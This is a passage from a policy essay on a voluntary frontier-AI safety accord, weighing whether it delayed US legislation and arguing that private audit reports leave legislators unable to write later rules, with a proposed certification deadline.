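But the accord can't have caused all of the inaction around it. The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed, and Cruz gave other reasons for blocking Warner's bill. He thought it gave too much power to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Showing that the accord prevented a law would require finding legislators who were ready to vote for one and changed their minds because of the accord. The more likely danger is that the accord makes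 future inaction easier to defend.

Supporters reply that voluntary schemes produce the rules and the experienced auditors that a later law will need. Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, but noted that it left questions unanswered. The accord leaves room for turning its steps into law later, as Roll Call reported. This has happened before in AI, where companies invented safety frameworks and several governments then required them. Mayer and Gereffi give organic food as another example, since governments standardised its labels.

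That precedent only partly supports the reply. California could copy the idea of a safety framework because companies had published theirs, and legislators could see which topics they covered. Under the accord, auditors report to company boards and nobody has to publish anything. If the reports stay private, auditors will gain experience, but legislators will not learn which controls work or what a reasonable minimum would be. The August framework has the same defect, because outsiders can't read it and so can't use it to draft the next rulebook.

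Congress could pass a law now that requires certification from, say, 2029, even if nobody yet knows how to test developers against a standard. Companies, auditors and standards bodies would have until then to work out the details. The deadline would give developers a reason to finish, which the cocoa companies lost when the bill on their industry was dropped. Illinois has already done something similar by giving developers until 2028 to find an auditor, though it lets them choose their own safety limits.
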